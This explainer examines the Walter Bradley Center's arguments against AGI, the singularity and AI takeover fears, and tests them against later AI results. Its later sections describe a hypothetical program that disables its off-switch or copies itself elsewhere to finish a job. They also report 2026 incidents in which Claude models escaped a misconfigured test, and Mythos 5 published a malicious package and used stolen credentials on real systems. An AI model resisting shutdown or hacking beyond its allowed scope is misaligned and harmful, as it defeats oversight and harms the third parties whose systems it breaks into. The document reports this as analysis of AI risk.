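# The Walter Bradley Center's skepticism of AGI, the singularity and AI existential risk

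## What the Walter Bradley Center is and what it disputes

The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a program of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle best known for promoting intelligent design, the idea that living things show evidence of an intelligent designer. The center opened in 2018. It publishes Mind Matters, a news and commentary site with a podcast and signed articles by engineers, economists, philosophers and brain surgeons. Most of these writers doubt that computers will ever match the human mind, and regard predictions that they will, whether hopeful or frightening, as hype.

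Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the usual account, AGI leads to superintelligence because better AI helps to make better AI. If this process ever continues without people, which Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls a "big if", the gains could compound until nobody can understand what the machines are doing. The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes ours and change accelerates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the idea famous, expects people to merge with computers by 2045.

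An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites experts who rank the extinction danger from AI alongside nuclear war, and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. People who fear extinction from AI mostly fear that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

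Doubt about some of these claims is common outside the center. Fortune (2025) contrasted the forecasts of company leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who saw systems that point to AGI "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could come as early as 2026, with the views of the many researchers who attribute such talk to marketing. The center's writers go further than most of those researchers, and several do so for reasons that have little to do with the current state of the technology.

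### Founding and namesake

Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University in Texas, and William Dembski, a mathematician and leading theorist of intelligent design, founded the center. In AI and Faith's interview *Talking with Robert Marks*, Marks traces the partnership to a dispute with Baylor. He had posted some of their joint work on intelligent design on Baylor's servers, the university shut the site down, and Marks hired a lawyer. The dispute drew the two men closer to Walter Bradley, an older engineer they both admired. Dembski later went into business and paid to start the center, and Marks became its director.

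They found it a home at the Discovery Institute, which Bruce Chapman and George Gilder had founded in 1990. The institute runs its campaign for intelligent design through a separate program, the Center for Science and Culture. It announced the new center in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), which opens with the question of whether people are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots". The announcement cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end in human extinction and criticizes media with an interest in scaremongering. So the extinction debate was on the center's agenda before its official launch in Seattle on July 11. A second launch followed in Dallas that November.

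Bradley was a mechanical engineer, not an AI researcher. He taught for more than 45 years at the Colorado School of Mines, Texas A&M and Baylor, and worked on metals, polymers and composites, according to Baylor Magazine's *Walter L. Bradley* (2025). Late in his career he helped coconut farmers in poor countries sell the husks as industrial fiber. With Charles Thaxton and Roger Olsen he wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984). The book argued that undirected chemistry could not explain the first living things, and the intelligent design movement counts it among its founding texts. Bradley died on July 2, 2025, at 81. Marks's obituary in Mind Matters, *Dr. Walter L. Bradley (1943–2025)* (2025), describes the center as carrying on his legacy.

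### The mission, and Dembski's launch statement

According to its *About the Center* page, the Walter Bradley Center's mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, and not only in degree, from animals and machines. The center's staff oppose both the "techno-utopians" who expect smart machines to save us and the "techno-dystopians" who expect machines to replace us. Their practical agenda covers education for an automated economy, healthy habits with digital devices, and technology for developing countries, an interest that owes much to Bradley's work with coconuts.

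Human exceptionalism is a premise here, but Marks treated it as a conclusion when he told AI and Faith that it "is a given" because there are human attributes that AI will never duplicate. Together, the two arguments are circular unless independent evidence shows that AI will never duplicate those attributes. Marks thinks the mathematics of computer science supports that claim, so much of the center's case depends on whether it does.

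Dembski made the case at more length in *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, his remarks for the launch, which Marks read aloud because Dembski could not attend. He argues against "computational reductionism", the belief that everything, including human thought, reduces to artificial intelligence. He finds "zero evidence" that machines will reach human intelligence, and therefore no reason to worry that they will.

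Dembski argues that every success of AI up to 2018, from chess and Go to web search, came from an algorithm that people had fitted to one narrow problem. Adding more such algorithms, he says, only makes a bigger library. A machine takeover would need a "master algorithm" that could pick the right one for any situation, and Dembski saw no progress toward this. As a mathematical reason to expect none, he cites the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and Bill Macready, which show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. He concludes that a universal problem solver does not exist. He says humans do have a general faculty for matching their abilities to their problems, a contrast he credits to Descartes.

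The mathematical step is weaker than it looks. A machine with a person's range would have to do well on the sorts of problems that arise in the actual world, not on all possible problems, most of which are patternless noise. The theorems don't rule out such a machine. If they did, they would rule out human generality as well. Dembski can exempt humans only by assuming that human thought isn't an algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

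His survey of the field is also out of date. It fairly described a chess program but does not describe present-day language models, because a single model can draft essays, write software and answer questions about law or medicine.

Dembski wrote of the master algorithm, "I'm not saying it's impossible", only that he saw no evidence of progress. That is hard to reconcile with a theorem that is supposed to rule it out. His main worry was that people would come to regard themselves as machines and think less of themselves for it. He thought this more likely than machines rising to the human level.

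### The link to intelligent design

The center and the intelligent design movement both oppose the doctrine that matter and mechanism account for everything, including the mind. The philosopher Barbara Forrest, a longtime critic of the movement, quotes its aim as "to defeat scientific materialism". In his launch statement, Dembski blames "scientific materialism" for the notion that humanity is obsolete. He also praises Bradley for arguing that the universe gives evidence of an intelligence that does not reduce to the motions of matter. If there is a mind behind nature, and minds are not mechanisms, then no combination of mechanisms should amount to a mind.

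People at the institute openly connect the Mind Matters podcast to intelligent design. A sister program, Intelligent Design the Future, rebroadcasts the podcast. According to its show notes for *A Dose of Engineering Realism Over AI Hype* (2026), Mind Matters will not often discuss intelligent design explicitly, but its regular topics (the nature of intelligence, the origin of information and human uniqueness) are central to the theory.

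The two causes share some mathematics as well as an outlook. Marks and Dembski developed what they call conservation of information, the claim that a search can beat blind chance only if it already contains information about its target. They built it as an argument against unguided evolution, and Dembski used it against AGI in his launch statement. Intelligent Design the Future titled an August 2026 rebroadcast *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*.

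Bradley also offered a looser analogy at the Dallas launch. He said that when he first read the scientific literature on the origin of life, the claims struck him as "absolutely like science fiction", with very little behind them. *Walter Bradley*, Mind Matters' report of the talk, extends the complaint to AI, saying that inflated claims about thinking machines spread because so many people are invested in them. That may be a fair description of some company forecasts, but it is a claim about motives and doesn't show whether the forecasts are wrong.

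Scientists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design as pseudoscience, and in 2005 a US federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that it is not science. Readers still have to judge arguments about AI on their merits, since a theorem about what programs cannot do is true whoever cites it. This history matters only when an argument about AI borrows a premise from the case against evolution, as Dembski's does, because that premise then needs its own defense.

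### Impossible, or not by these methods

People who write for or appear on Mind Matters make different claims that often sound alike. Some hold that no computer could ever have a human mind, whatever its speed or program, while others hold only that current methods will not lead to one.

Marks is the leading advocate of the view that AGI is impossible in principle. He still directs the center and was hosting its podcast in June 2026. COSM's *Robert J. Marks* also lists him as editor-in-chief of *BIO-Complexity*, a journal devoted to intelligent design. His book *Non-Computable You* argues that some human capacities are non-computable, meaning no step-by-step procedure can produce them on any machine. He told AI and Faith that these include creativity, understanding and sentience.

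George Gilder, the institute's co-founder and a technology enthusiast, organizes its COSM conference. He summarizes his view in the subtitle of *Gaming AI* (2020), *Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs*. Denyse O'Leary, a science journalist, edits the site's written content, according to Mind Matters' *About* page, and so does much to set its tone. Her own articles defend human exceptionalism and attack attempts to explain consciousness in purely physical terms, but they are seldom about computing.

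Winston Ewert, a programmer who wrote a book with Marks and Dembski on the mathematics of evolution, reaches a similar conclusion from a premise that Marks would resist. Ewert thinks the mind's problem-solving can be modeled as a sophisticated algorithm. But he also holds, based on a classic result about the limits of programs, that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself, which Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert* presents as a challenge to the singularity. The center, by contrast, describes its work as concerning "nonalgorithmic aspects of human creativity". It publishes both men, though part of Marks's case depends on this kind of thinking being nonalgorithmic, so either that part of his case or Ewert's model of the mind must be wrong.

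The economist Gary Smith and the computer scientist Erik Larson, who have both written for Mind Matters, make the more modest claim. Smith's *The AI Delusion* (2018) argues that computers find statistical patterns without knowing what the data mean, so they cannot tell a cause from a coincidence, and that the danger is in trusting them anyway. Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) concerns abduction, the everyday inference from a few clues to a plausible explanation. Larson argues that nobody knows how to program abduction and that more data will not supply it. He rejects the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, but leaves open whether a future discovery could produce it. Donald Wunsch, an AI engineer at Missouri University of Science and Technology and Marks's guest in June 2026, also belongs in this group. His paper is titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Nowhere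 Near, Artificial Specific Stupidity Is Already Here*.

Dembski presents a theorem against universal problem solvers but says he is not calling them impossible. Mind Matters (2020) listed him as a Distinguished Fellow, and he still contributes to the site's discussions of AI.

Different evidence bears on the two positions. The claim about present methods weakens each time a model does something that Smith or Larson said such models could not do. No benchmark result can refute Marks in the same way, since he can always reply that the machine computes the answer without understanding it. His claim needs a proof, and *Will AI Succeed?*, one half of a planned debate book, makes this its main reply. Whether some part of thinking is computable is a mathematical question, so only a mathematical argument could show that it is not. No such argument is generally accepted, as Turing's proof about halting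 programs is. The lack of an accepted proof does not show that machines will succeed, but it means the center has not yet justified saying that they never will.

A contributor could hold any of these positions without sharing the center's religious outlook. Marks speaks freely about his Christianity, but when AI and Faith asked how the fellows deal with secular and religious orthodoxies, he said that each has a separate perspective and that he could answer only for himself. An atheist could also make Smith's point about patterns and causes. Kurzweil himself has spoken at Gilder's conference.

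The center makes three claims against the AI forecasters. The first is that the singularity will not come, because machines cannot acquire or surpass the human mind. The second is that warnings of an AI takeover are hype, since they depend on abilities that machines lack and, according to Marks, will never have. The third is that the real risks come from people who use AI to do harm and people who trust it too much. Academics with no tie to the center have similar concerns. In NYU's *AGI's ETA*, Julian Togelius worries less about superintelligent machines than about a society that hands over so much of its thinking that little room remains for human excellence. Dembski argued in 2018 that the people keenest to put machines in charge are totalitarians, who want control "exercised not by machines but through machines".

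## Why the center says the singularity will not happen

In October 2019, Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, presented his forecast of the singularity at COSM, a skeptical conference sponsored by the Walter Bradley Center. Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on the continued exponential growth of computing power. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge by 2045, and told the audience, "Our intelligence will then be a combination of our biological and non-biological intelligence."

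Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?* reports a panel's replies to Kurzweil. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned that people who extrapolate exponentials "can be exponentially wrong". He also imagined a press release announcing an artificial scientist, and thought most people would see through it. Robert Marks predicted that people would come to see the singularity as they now see the homunculus, the artificial person that alchemists hoped to make and that chemists gave up on once they understood nature better. But alchemists also hoped to turn other metals into gold, and nuclear physicists eventually did that, in tiny amounts and at enormous cost. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the singularity will be abandoned like the homunculus or eventually achieved like the gold.

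One of Kurzweil's examples was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, which he said needed no instructions to beat people at the board game Go. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, replied that a human still had to define its incentives and encode the assumptions. He was right, since DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules and the reward for winning. But the program found its own strategy by playing against itself, and it became better at Go than any of them.

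Gilder calls the idea of a singularity "delusional". In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* he tells Marks that a map of the connections in one human brain would take up about as much data as a map of the entire internet, while the brain runs on 12 to 14 watts. This shows how efficient the brain is, but a less efficient machine can still outperform a more efficient one if it has enough power. Marks makes a more fundamental objection in the same conversation, which is that superintelligence would require software that creates better software, which in turn does the same, and he holds that no software can be creative.

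### Marks's argument from algorithms

Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, starts from the fact that computers only run algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures. Some tasks have no algorithm. He says people do such tasks every day when they feel, understand and create, and he concludes that no computer will ever do them, however fast it is.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some tasks have no algorithm. His example was the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program, H, could do this correctly for every program. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. The theorem rules out only a program that is right in every case, so a program could still be right in many cases.

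Marks's main example of something non-computable in people is the taste of a lemon. He argues that no description can convey it to a man born without taste or smell, and that no programmer can write it into software for the same reason. He may be right that computers feel nothing, but Turing's theorem doesn't support the lemon argument. The theorem is about questions that have answers, such as whether a program stops, and a taste is not the answer to a question. The claim about feelings therefore has to be defended as philosophy.

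Creativity and understanding are different, because they affect what a person can do. Here the theorem could support Marks's argument if people solved problems that no program could. One objection is that people can't solve the halting problem either. Mind Matters answered in 2018 that people might be "partial halting oracles", more powerful than any machine but short of perfect. That is coherent, but evidence for it is hard to find, because ordinary programs also settle many halting questions, and a program can look up any finite list of correct answers in a table. People have only ever solved finitely many problems, so no record of human achievement could show that the mind is non-computable.

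Winston Ewert, who did his graduate work with Marks, argues in Mind Matters' *The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm And Its Implications* (2025) that people who think the mind beats algorithms are comparing it with today's programs, when they should compare it with "any algorithm that could exist". He also sees signs that human minds have the limits of an algorithm. In the busy beaver game, programmers look for the largest number that a program of a given length can produce before it stops. People have worked out the answer for very short programs and then, as Ewert says in the interview that Intelligent Design the Future rebroadcast, "fizzled out".

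The physicist Roger Penrose argues more directly that mathematical insight must be more than rule-following. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, yet Penrose holds that a mathematician can see that the statement is true. Critics usually reply that she can see this only if she knows the axioms are consistent. If her brain follows rules, they are too complicated for her to know whether they are consistent, and they may not be, since mathematicians make mistakes.

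Marks also takes the suddenness of some ideas as evidence that no procedure produced them. The root idea of Penrose's 1965 paper on cosmology came to him during a lull in conversation, as he waited to cross a street, and Carl Friedrich Gauss and Nikola Tesla compared their own best ideas to lightning. But being unable to trace a procedure is poor evidence that there isn't one. Nobody can report how they recognize a friend's face, yet Marks lists face recognition among the things that brains and computers both do algorithmically.

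To argue that AI lacks understanding, Marks relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of filing cabinets. When a question in Chinese comes through a slot, he finds the matching card, copies out the reply printed on it and passes it back. People outside think he understands Chinese. Marks says that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a very large Chinese Room, and that all AI is like this. Many philosophers object that the whole system, including the cabinets, could understand Chinese. This dispute hardly matters for the singularity, because Searle's story assumes that the room's answers are good. If the room can answer any question as well as a native speaker, then lack of understanding does not limit performance.

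Marks partly concedes this. He expects that AI may one day simulate common sense, and insists only that it will never understand what it is doing. In support, he quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued that a machine exposed only to language cannot learn to understand the world. More recently, in Quanta's *The Joy of Why*, Mitchell called AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and said researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. On that view, a machine could be very capable without thinking as people do.

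Marks favors a test of creativity that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that a computing machine could not originate anything. A program passes if it does something that neither its programmer nor an expert can explain. Marks says AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, fails the test because it only did what it was trained to do, which was play Go, even though one of its moves against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 astonished its makers. He would have counted it as creative if it had beaten all challengers at Parcheesi or started talking trash.

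Marks's reading no longer tests whether anyone can explain the result. A large language model might easily pass the test as Bringsjord worded it, since its engineers can't fully account for most of what it writes. It is hard to see how any program could pass on Marks's reading, because someone can always say that the program's code allowed what it did.

For the US Office of Naval Research, Marks and a colleague had a computer evolve rules for a simulated swarm of "dweebs" that "bullies" chased and killed. The goal was to keep the swarm alive as long as possible. In the winning strategy, which nobody had written into the code, a single dweeb led all the bullies around in circles while the others huddled in a corner. Marks credits the programmers, who had told the computer what to search for. Whoever deserves the credit, the computer found a strategy that the programmers had not thought of,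 and self-improving software would need that ability.

On superintelligence, Marks writes that AI cannot write ever better AI because creativity is "by definition non-algorithmic". That definition leaves open whether software can write better software without creativity.

### Ewert's limit on self-improvement

Ewert accepts that human problem-solving is algorithmic but still rules out the singularity. He measures intelligence by what he calls an accurate partial halting detector, a procedure that correctly tells whether some programs, though not all, will stop. A more intelligent mind, on this measure, can settle more cases. Many questions can be put in this form. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when Ewert discussed it, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 88 is 17 + 71. A program could try each even number in turn and stop at the first exception, so anyone who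 knows whether it stops knows whether the conjecture is true. Likewise, a conclusion follows from its premises if a search through all possible proofs eventually stops.

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in the Discovery Institute's book *Minding the Brain*, Ewert (2024) argues that building a detector requires knowing that it is correct. Checking it is itself a halting question, namely whether a search for its mistakes would ever find one. By Turing's reasoning, a detector cannot verify itself, and Ewert infers that it can verify only detectors weaker than itself. He concludes that an accurate partial detector can come only from a more powerful one, so people will never build a machine that matches them, and no machine will build a better machine. He adds that the human mind must ultimately come from something non-computational. Ewert says that Turing's theorem is standard and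 that the inference from it is his own.

The inference fails. Suppose a detector runs any program for a million steps, outputs "it stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise gives no answer. This detector is never wrong. Raising the limit to two million steps produces a detector that is also never wrong and settles every case the first one did, plus some others. A few lines of code could make that change repeatedly.

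Ewert grants in the interview that one can always extend a detector by adding a new pattern for it to recognize, but says that whoever knows the addition is correct must already have the extra intelligence. That isn't true in this example. One short proof shows that every version is accurate, whatever the number of steps, and a person can know the proof without knowing which programs the larger version will catch.

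More steps give a detector only more patience, of course. To see a simple program produce something more skillful than itself, suppose that a program for sorting records has 20 on/off settings. Each one speeds the program up when set correctly, whatever the others are. A short search loop can tune it:

1. Copy the best version so far.
2. Flip one setting in the copy at random.
3. Time both versions on the same records.
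4. Keep the faster one and start again.

If all 20 settings start out wrong, the loop takes an average of 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) trials, or about 72, to get them all right, although there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, more than a million. The loop itself scores zero at sorting records, but it produces a very good sorter.

Turing's theorem does rule out any general method for guaranteeing that an arbitrary winner of such a search will behave correctly on every possible input. But the winner can still be better than both its predecessor and the loop. Human engineers usually have no such guarantee either, because they test their programs on a sample of cases and release them without a proof.

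Ewert might object that the score already contains the answer. He makes this criticism of Richard Dawkins's well-known simulation of evolution, and it is fair there, because Dawkins wrote the phrase the program arrives at, "Methinks it is like a weasel," into the scoring rule. But a stopwatch contains no list of correct settings, just as the rules for winning at Go contain no winning strategy. A person still has to choose the goal, as Montañez said.

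The loop also stops finding improvements after about 72 trials, because the sorter is then as fast as its settings allow. So the example shows that self-improvement is possible, but not that it would ever become the runaway improvement the singularity requires.

To his credit, Ewert makes a testable prediction. He says AI should keep getting closer to human intelligence without matching it, and he agreed that a singularity would change his mind.

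### Has progress stalled?

Other Mind Matters contributors argue from the weaknesses of language models. *Why GPT-3 Can't Understand Anything* (2022), about an OpenAI model from 2020, says that such systems have no memory, only probabilistic associations. It calculates that a model with a 10% chance of going off topic in each exchange will probably have strayed after seven exchanges. The arithmetic is correct, since the chance of going off topic at least once in seven exchanges is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

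The calculation assumes that each exchange is independent of the last and that a model that strays never comes back. In practice, a user can correct it by saying "that's not what I asked". If a model that has strayed has an even chance of returning at each exchange, the chance that it is off topic at the seventh is about 17%, and stays there however long the conversation lasts. The errors are not independent either, because a chatbot uses the earlier conversation to write each reply, which can help it recover or lead it to build on a mistake. Either way, the figure of 52% comes from the assumptions and is little evidence of whether a machine can understand.

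In April 2025, the economist Gary Smith made a broader case in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models*, which he subtitled a "lack-of-progress report". He pointed out that a tenth chemistry book teaches a model less than the first did. He also attacked a 2022 paper in which researchers at Google and elsewhere argued that new abilities emerge once a model is large enough. Their charts had a logarithmic scale, on which each step to the right multiplies the model's size, so steady or even slowing gains can look like a sudden takeoff. Companies also pay experts to correct a model's mistakes, which Smith thought only showed that no one could trust the model with questions the experts had not foreseen.

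Smith was right about the charts, and right to doubt Sam Altman's prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025. But even with diminishing returns, a company can keep improving its models by spending ten times as much. Developers also had other ways to improve their models, and were already training them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is the same search loop on an enormous scale.

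Erik Larson, a fellow of another Discovery Institute program, made a more precise version of the argument in a two-part essay in May 2025. In Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* (2025), he argues that intelligence means doing tasks one has never seen and has not been prepared for. In the sequel, Mind Matters' *Part 2* (2025), he borrows a distinction from the AI researcher François Chollet between examples that are new to a system but that its developers anticipated, and the harder test of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for the harder kind. Larson reported that the best systems essentially failed the latest version, and wrote that progress toward real generalization "is nil".

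That was a fair reading of the scores at the time. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Even the lower score is far above those of the earlier models, on a test that Larson chose himself. He could fairly credit the 30-point gap between the setups to the developers, and he could also suspect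 that they trained their models on similar puzzles.

A mathematical proof produced by an internal Anthropic model is a harder case for Marks. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do substantially better. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted that assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes through a network. They had simplified and strengthened the model's proof.

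The discovery is significant even though the gain in speed is tiny. Marks had written that AI "will never generate a new creative flash of genius". He can still deny that the model was creative or understood its proof, but he cannot deny that it found something experts had thought impossible. The result is also some evidence against Ewert's forecast, because his measure includes proofs and a machine found this one before people did. Human mathematicians could follow the proof afterward, so he can still say that people are the more powerful detectors overall.

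Neither result shows AI improving AI, the step the singularity depends on. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to showing this in *TasteVal*, also from October 2026. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

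Etzioni's artificial scientist no longer sounds like an obvious joke, and Marks's claim that software cannot help to create better software now looks wrong if "better" means better performance. But the trend is less than a year old, so Etzioni's warning about exponentials still applies. People also chose the eight problems and decided what counted as success. Better experiments could speed up AI research for a while before progress runs into limits, as it does in the sorting loop. None of this is evidence for Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with machines by 2045, since a machine can become an excellent researcher without that happening.

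## Why the center calls warnings of AI takeover and extinction hype

Most of the center's case against fearing AI appears in two short articles by Robert Marks. *Not to Worry–AI Isn't Going to Take Over* (Marks, 2017) responds to Elon Musk's guess that AI was our biggest existential threat. Marks wrote it for The Stream, a Christian news site, and Mind Matters republished it in 2023. *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, published by Mind Matters in 2021, responds to an essay by the futurist George Dvorsky on how a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Marks called the essay one of the most irresponsible pieces about AI he had read in five years.

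The articles all argue that computers will never understand or want anything, so AI "is and will remain a tool", like fire or electricity. People can use a tool for evil or overlook its consequences, but in neither case does the machine intend the harm. People have feared dangerous tools before and then made them safer. The articles attribute the alarm about AI largely to people who want clicks, fame or sales.

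### Dynamite, electricity and Y2K

Marks's main historical examples are dynamite and alternating current. Alfred Nobel feared dynamite would disgrace his name. It is still dangerous, but people learned to handle it. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, backed public electrocutions of animals to show that Nikola Tesla's alternating current was deadly. Marks's most vivid case, the death of Topsy the elephant at Coney Island in 1903, is partly legend, since the contest between the currents had ended about a decade earlier. Today wall sockets carry alternating current, and Marks points out that a breaker will trip if someone sticks a fork in one.

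He added the Y2K scare to the list in 2023, according to Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show*. Mind Matters' unsigned 2018 article *AI machines taking over the world?* cites predictions from the first Earth Day, in 1970, that civilization would end within 15 or 30 years. It says "the usual muddle of public and private actions" was enough to reduce pollution.

In all these cases the danger shrank because people worked on it. Programmers spent years correcting dates before 2000, and much of the muddle after Earth Day consisted of new laws against pollution. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to keep AI under human control, makes this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts society's "culture of safety" to deal with AI, and Russell answers that such a culture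 consists of people pointing out what could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Marks's examples are therefore good reason to think safety work can succeed, but they don't justify ridiculing the people who ask for it.

In all of these cases, people could also learn from accidents. After a house fire, other houses are still standing, and an electrician can find out what went wrong and install breakers to prevent it from happening again. After human extinction, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

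Marks does agree with Musk that AI needs controls and that people might "produce something evil by accident", but he would rather hold companies responsible for what their AI does than have officials inspect everyone's code. In the reply to Dvorsky, he says that a potentially harmful system should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". He says that the voice assistant Alexa falls well short of that standard, but that its mistakes, such as playing the wrong song, don't kill anyone.

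That is a demanding standard. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If Hubinger is even roughly right, nobody could call superintelligence safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Marks can dismiss the worry only because he is certain no computer will ever be superintelligent.

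### Whether danger needs a mind

Marks's reassurance applies only to computers. In the 2017 article, he discusses a theory by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who think that quantum effects inside brain cells do something no computer can. Marks says a machine built on that principle would need a new name because it would not be a computer. "If we can build a human-like brain, be afraid," he writes. He therefore agrees with the people he criticizes that a machine with human abilities would be dangerous, but he denies that a computer could be such a machine, based on the argument from non-computability.

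In 2020 he gave a more ordinary reason: AI had no common sense. Mind Matters' *AI Is Not Nearly Smart Enough to Morph Into the Terminator* quotes him on the headline "Seven Foot Doctors Sue Hospital", which a computer might take to be about very tall doctors. He also cited Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. He said computers got about 50% of them right, the same as guessing between two choices. This reason no longer holds, because current language models resolve such sentences with little trouble.

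Neither reason covers a machine that is very capable but understands nothing, which is the kind Russell's case is about. Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue a fixed objective, and they cannot write down everything people care about. The more capable the system, the more damage it can do to whatever they left out. He cites social media algorithms that learned to increase clicks by manipulating what users prefer, though no one asked for that and the algorithms had no malice.

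A machine could also resist being switched off without any wish to live. Suppose a program ranks its plans only by their chance of finishing a job. Its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off first, and otherwise it always finishes, so leaving the switch alone gives it a 90% chance. Disabling the switch carries a 1% risk of ruining the job, which leaves a 99% chance of finishing, so the program picks that plan. A programmer could add a penalty for touching the switch, but the program might then pick a plan the penalty doesn't cover, such as running a copy of itself on another machine. A chess program can't do any of this because it has no information about its switch and no way to reach it. The danger grows with what a system can do and doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

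The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose skepticism Mind Matters quoted with approval in 2018, objects that a program clever enough to subvert society for a human goal would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the program might well recognize the problems, but they would not count against its plan unless someone had made avoiding them part of its goal. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. For example, Russell says, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

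Marks comes very close to this when he discusses HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He blames careless programming, saying that HAL's programmer "failed to specify that human beings were more important than the mission". This is a badly specified goal in Russell's sense. Marks even shows why the obvious repair, Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, fails. The law forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and Marks observes that a robot obeying it would disarm a policeman trying to taser a fleeing murder suspect. He concludes that the law needs amending, but Russell would expect the amended law to have gaps too.

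Marks's claim that harm never comes from intent within the machine is about who is to blame, and a machine can kill even when people are entirely to blame. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it wrong data, and 346 people died in two crashes. The program had no mind, and the pilots could not correct it in time. Regulators then grounded the plane, and Boeing changed the software. Marks expects problems with AI to be handled the same way.

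Marks and Russell still disagree about how capable a mindless system can become and whether people will always be able to correct it afterward. Recent results in mathematics and AI research count against Marks's view on capability. The best evidence on correction comes from a series of break-ins in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how three Claude models got into the computers of real organizations during tests. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each model was told that this was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards against hacking so that it could measure what the models could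 do.

The worst behavior came from Claude Mythos 5. It found a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and set out to publish it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To publish it, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

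Much of this fits Marks's picture of a tool that people set up badly. People had left the connection open, told the model that it was closed, and set no limits on where it could look. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model). In a longer September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence. It thinks none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

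Anthropic identified a mistake much like the one Marks attributes to HAL's programmer. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for giving up when there is no legitimate way to finish a task. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. It now thinks dropping the exercises was an error that probably made the model less aligned.

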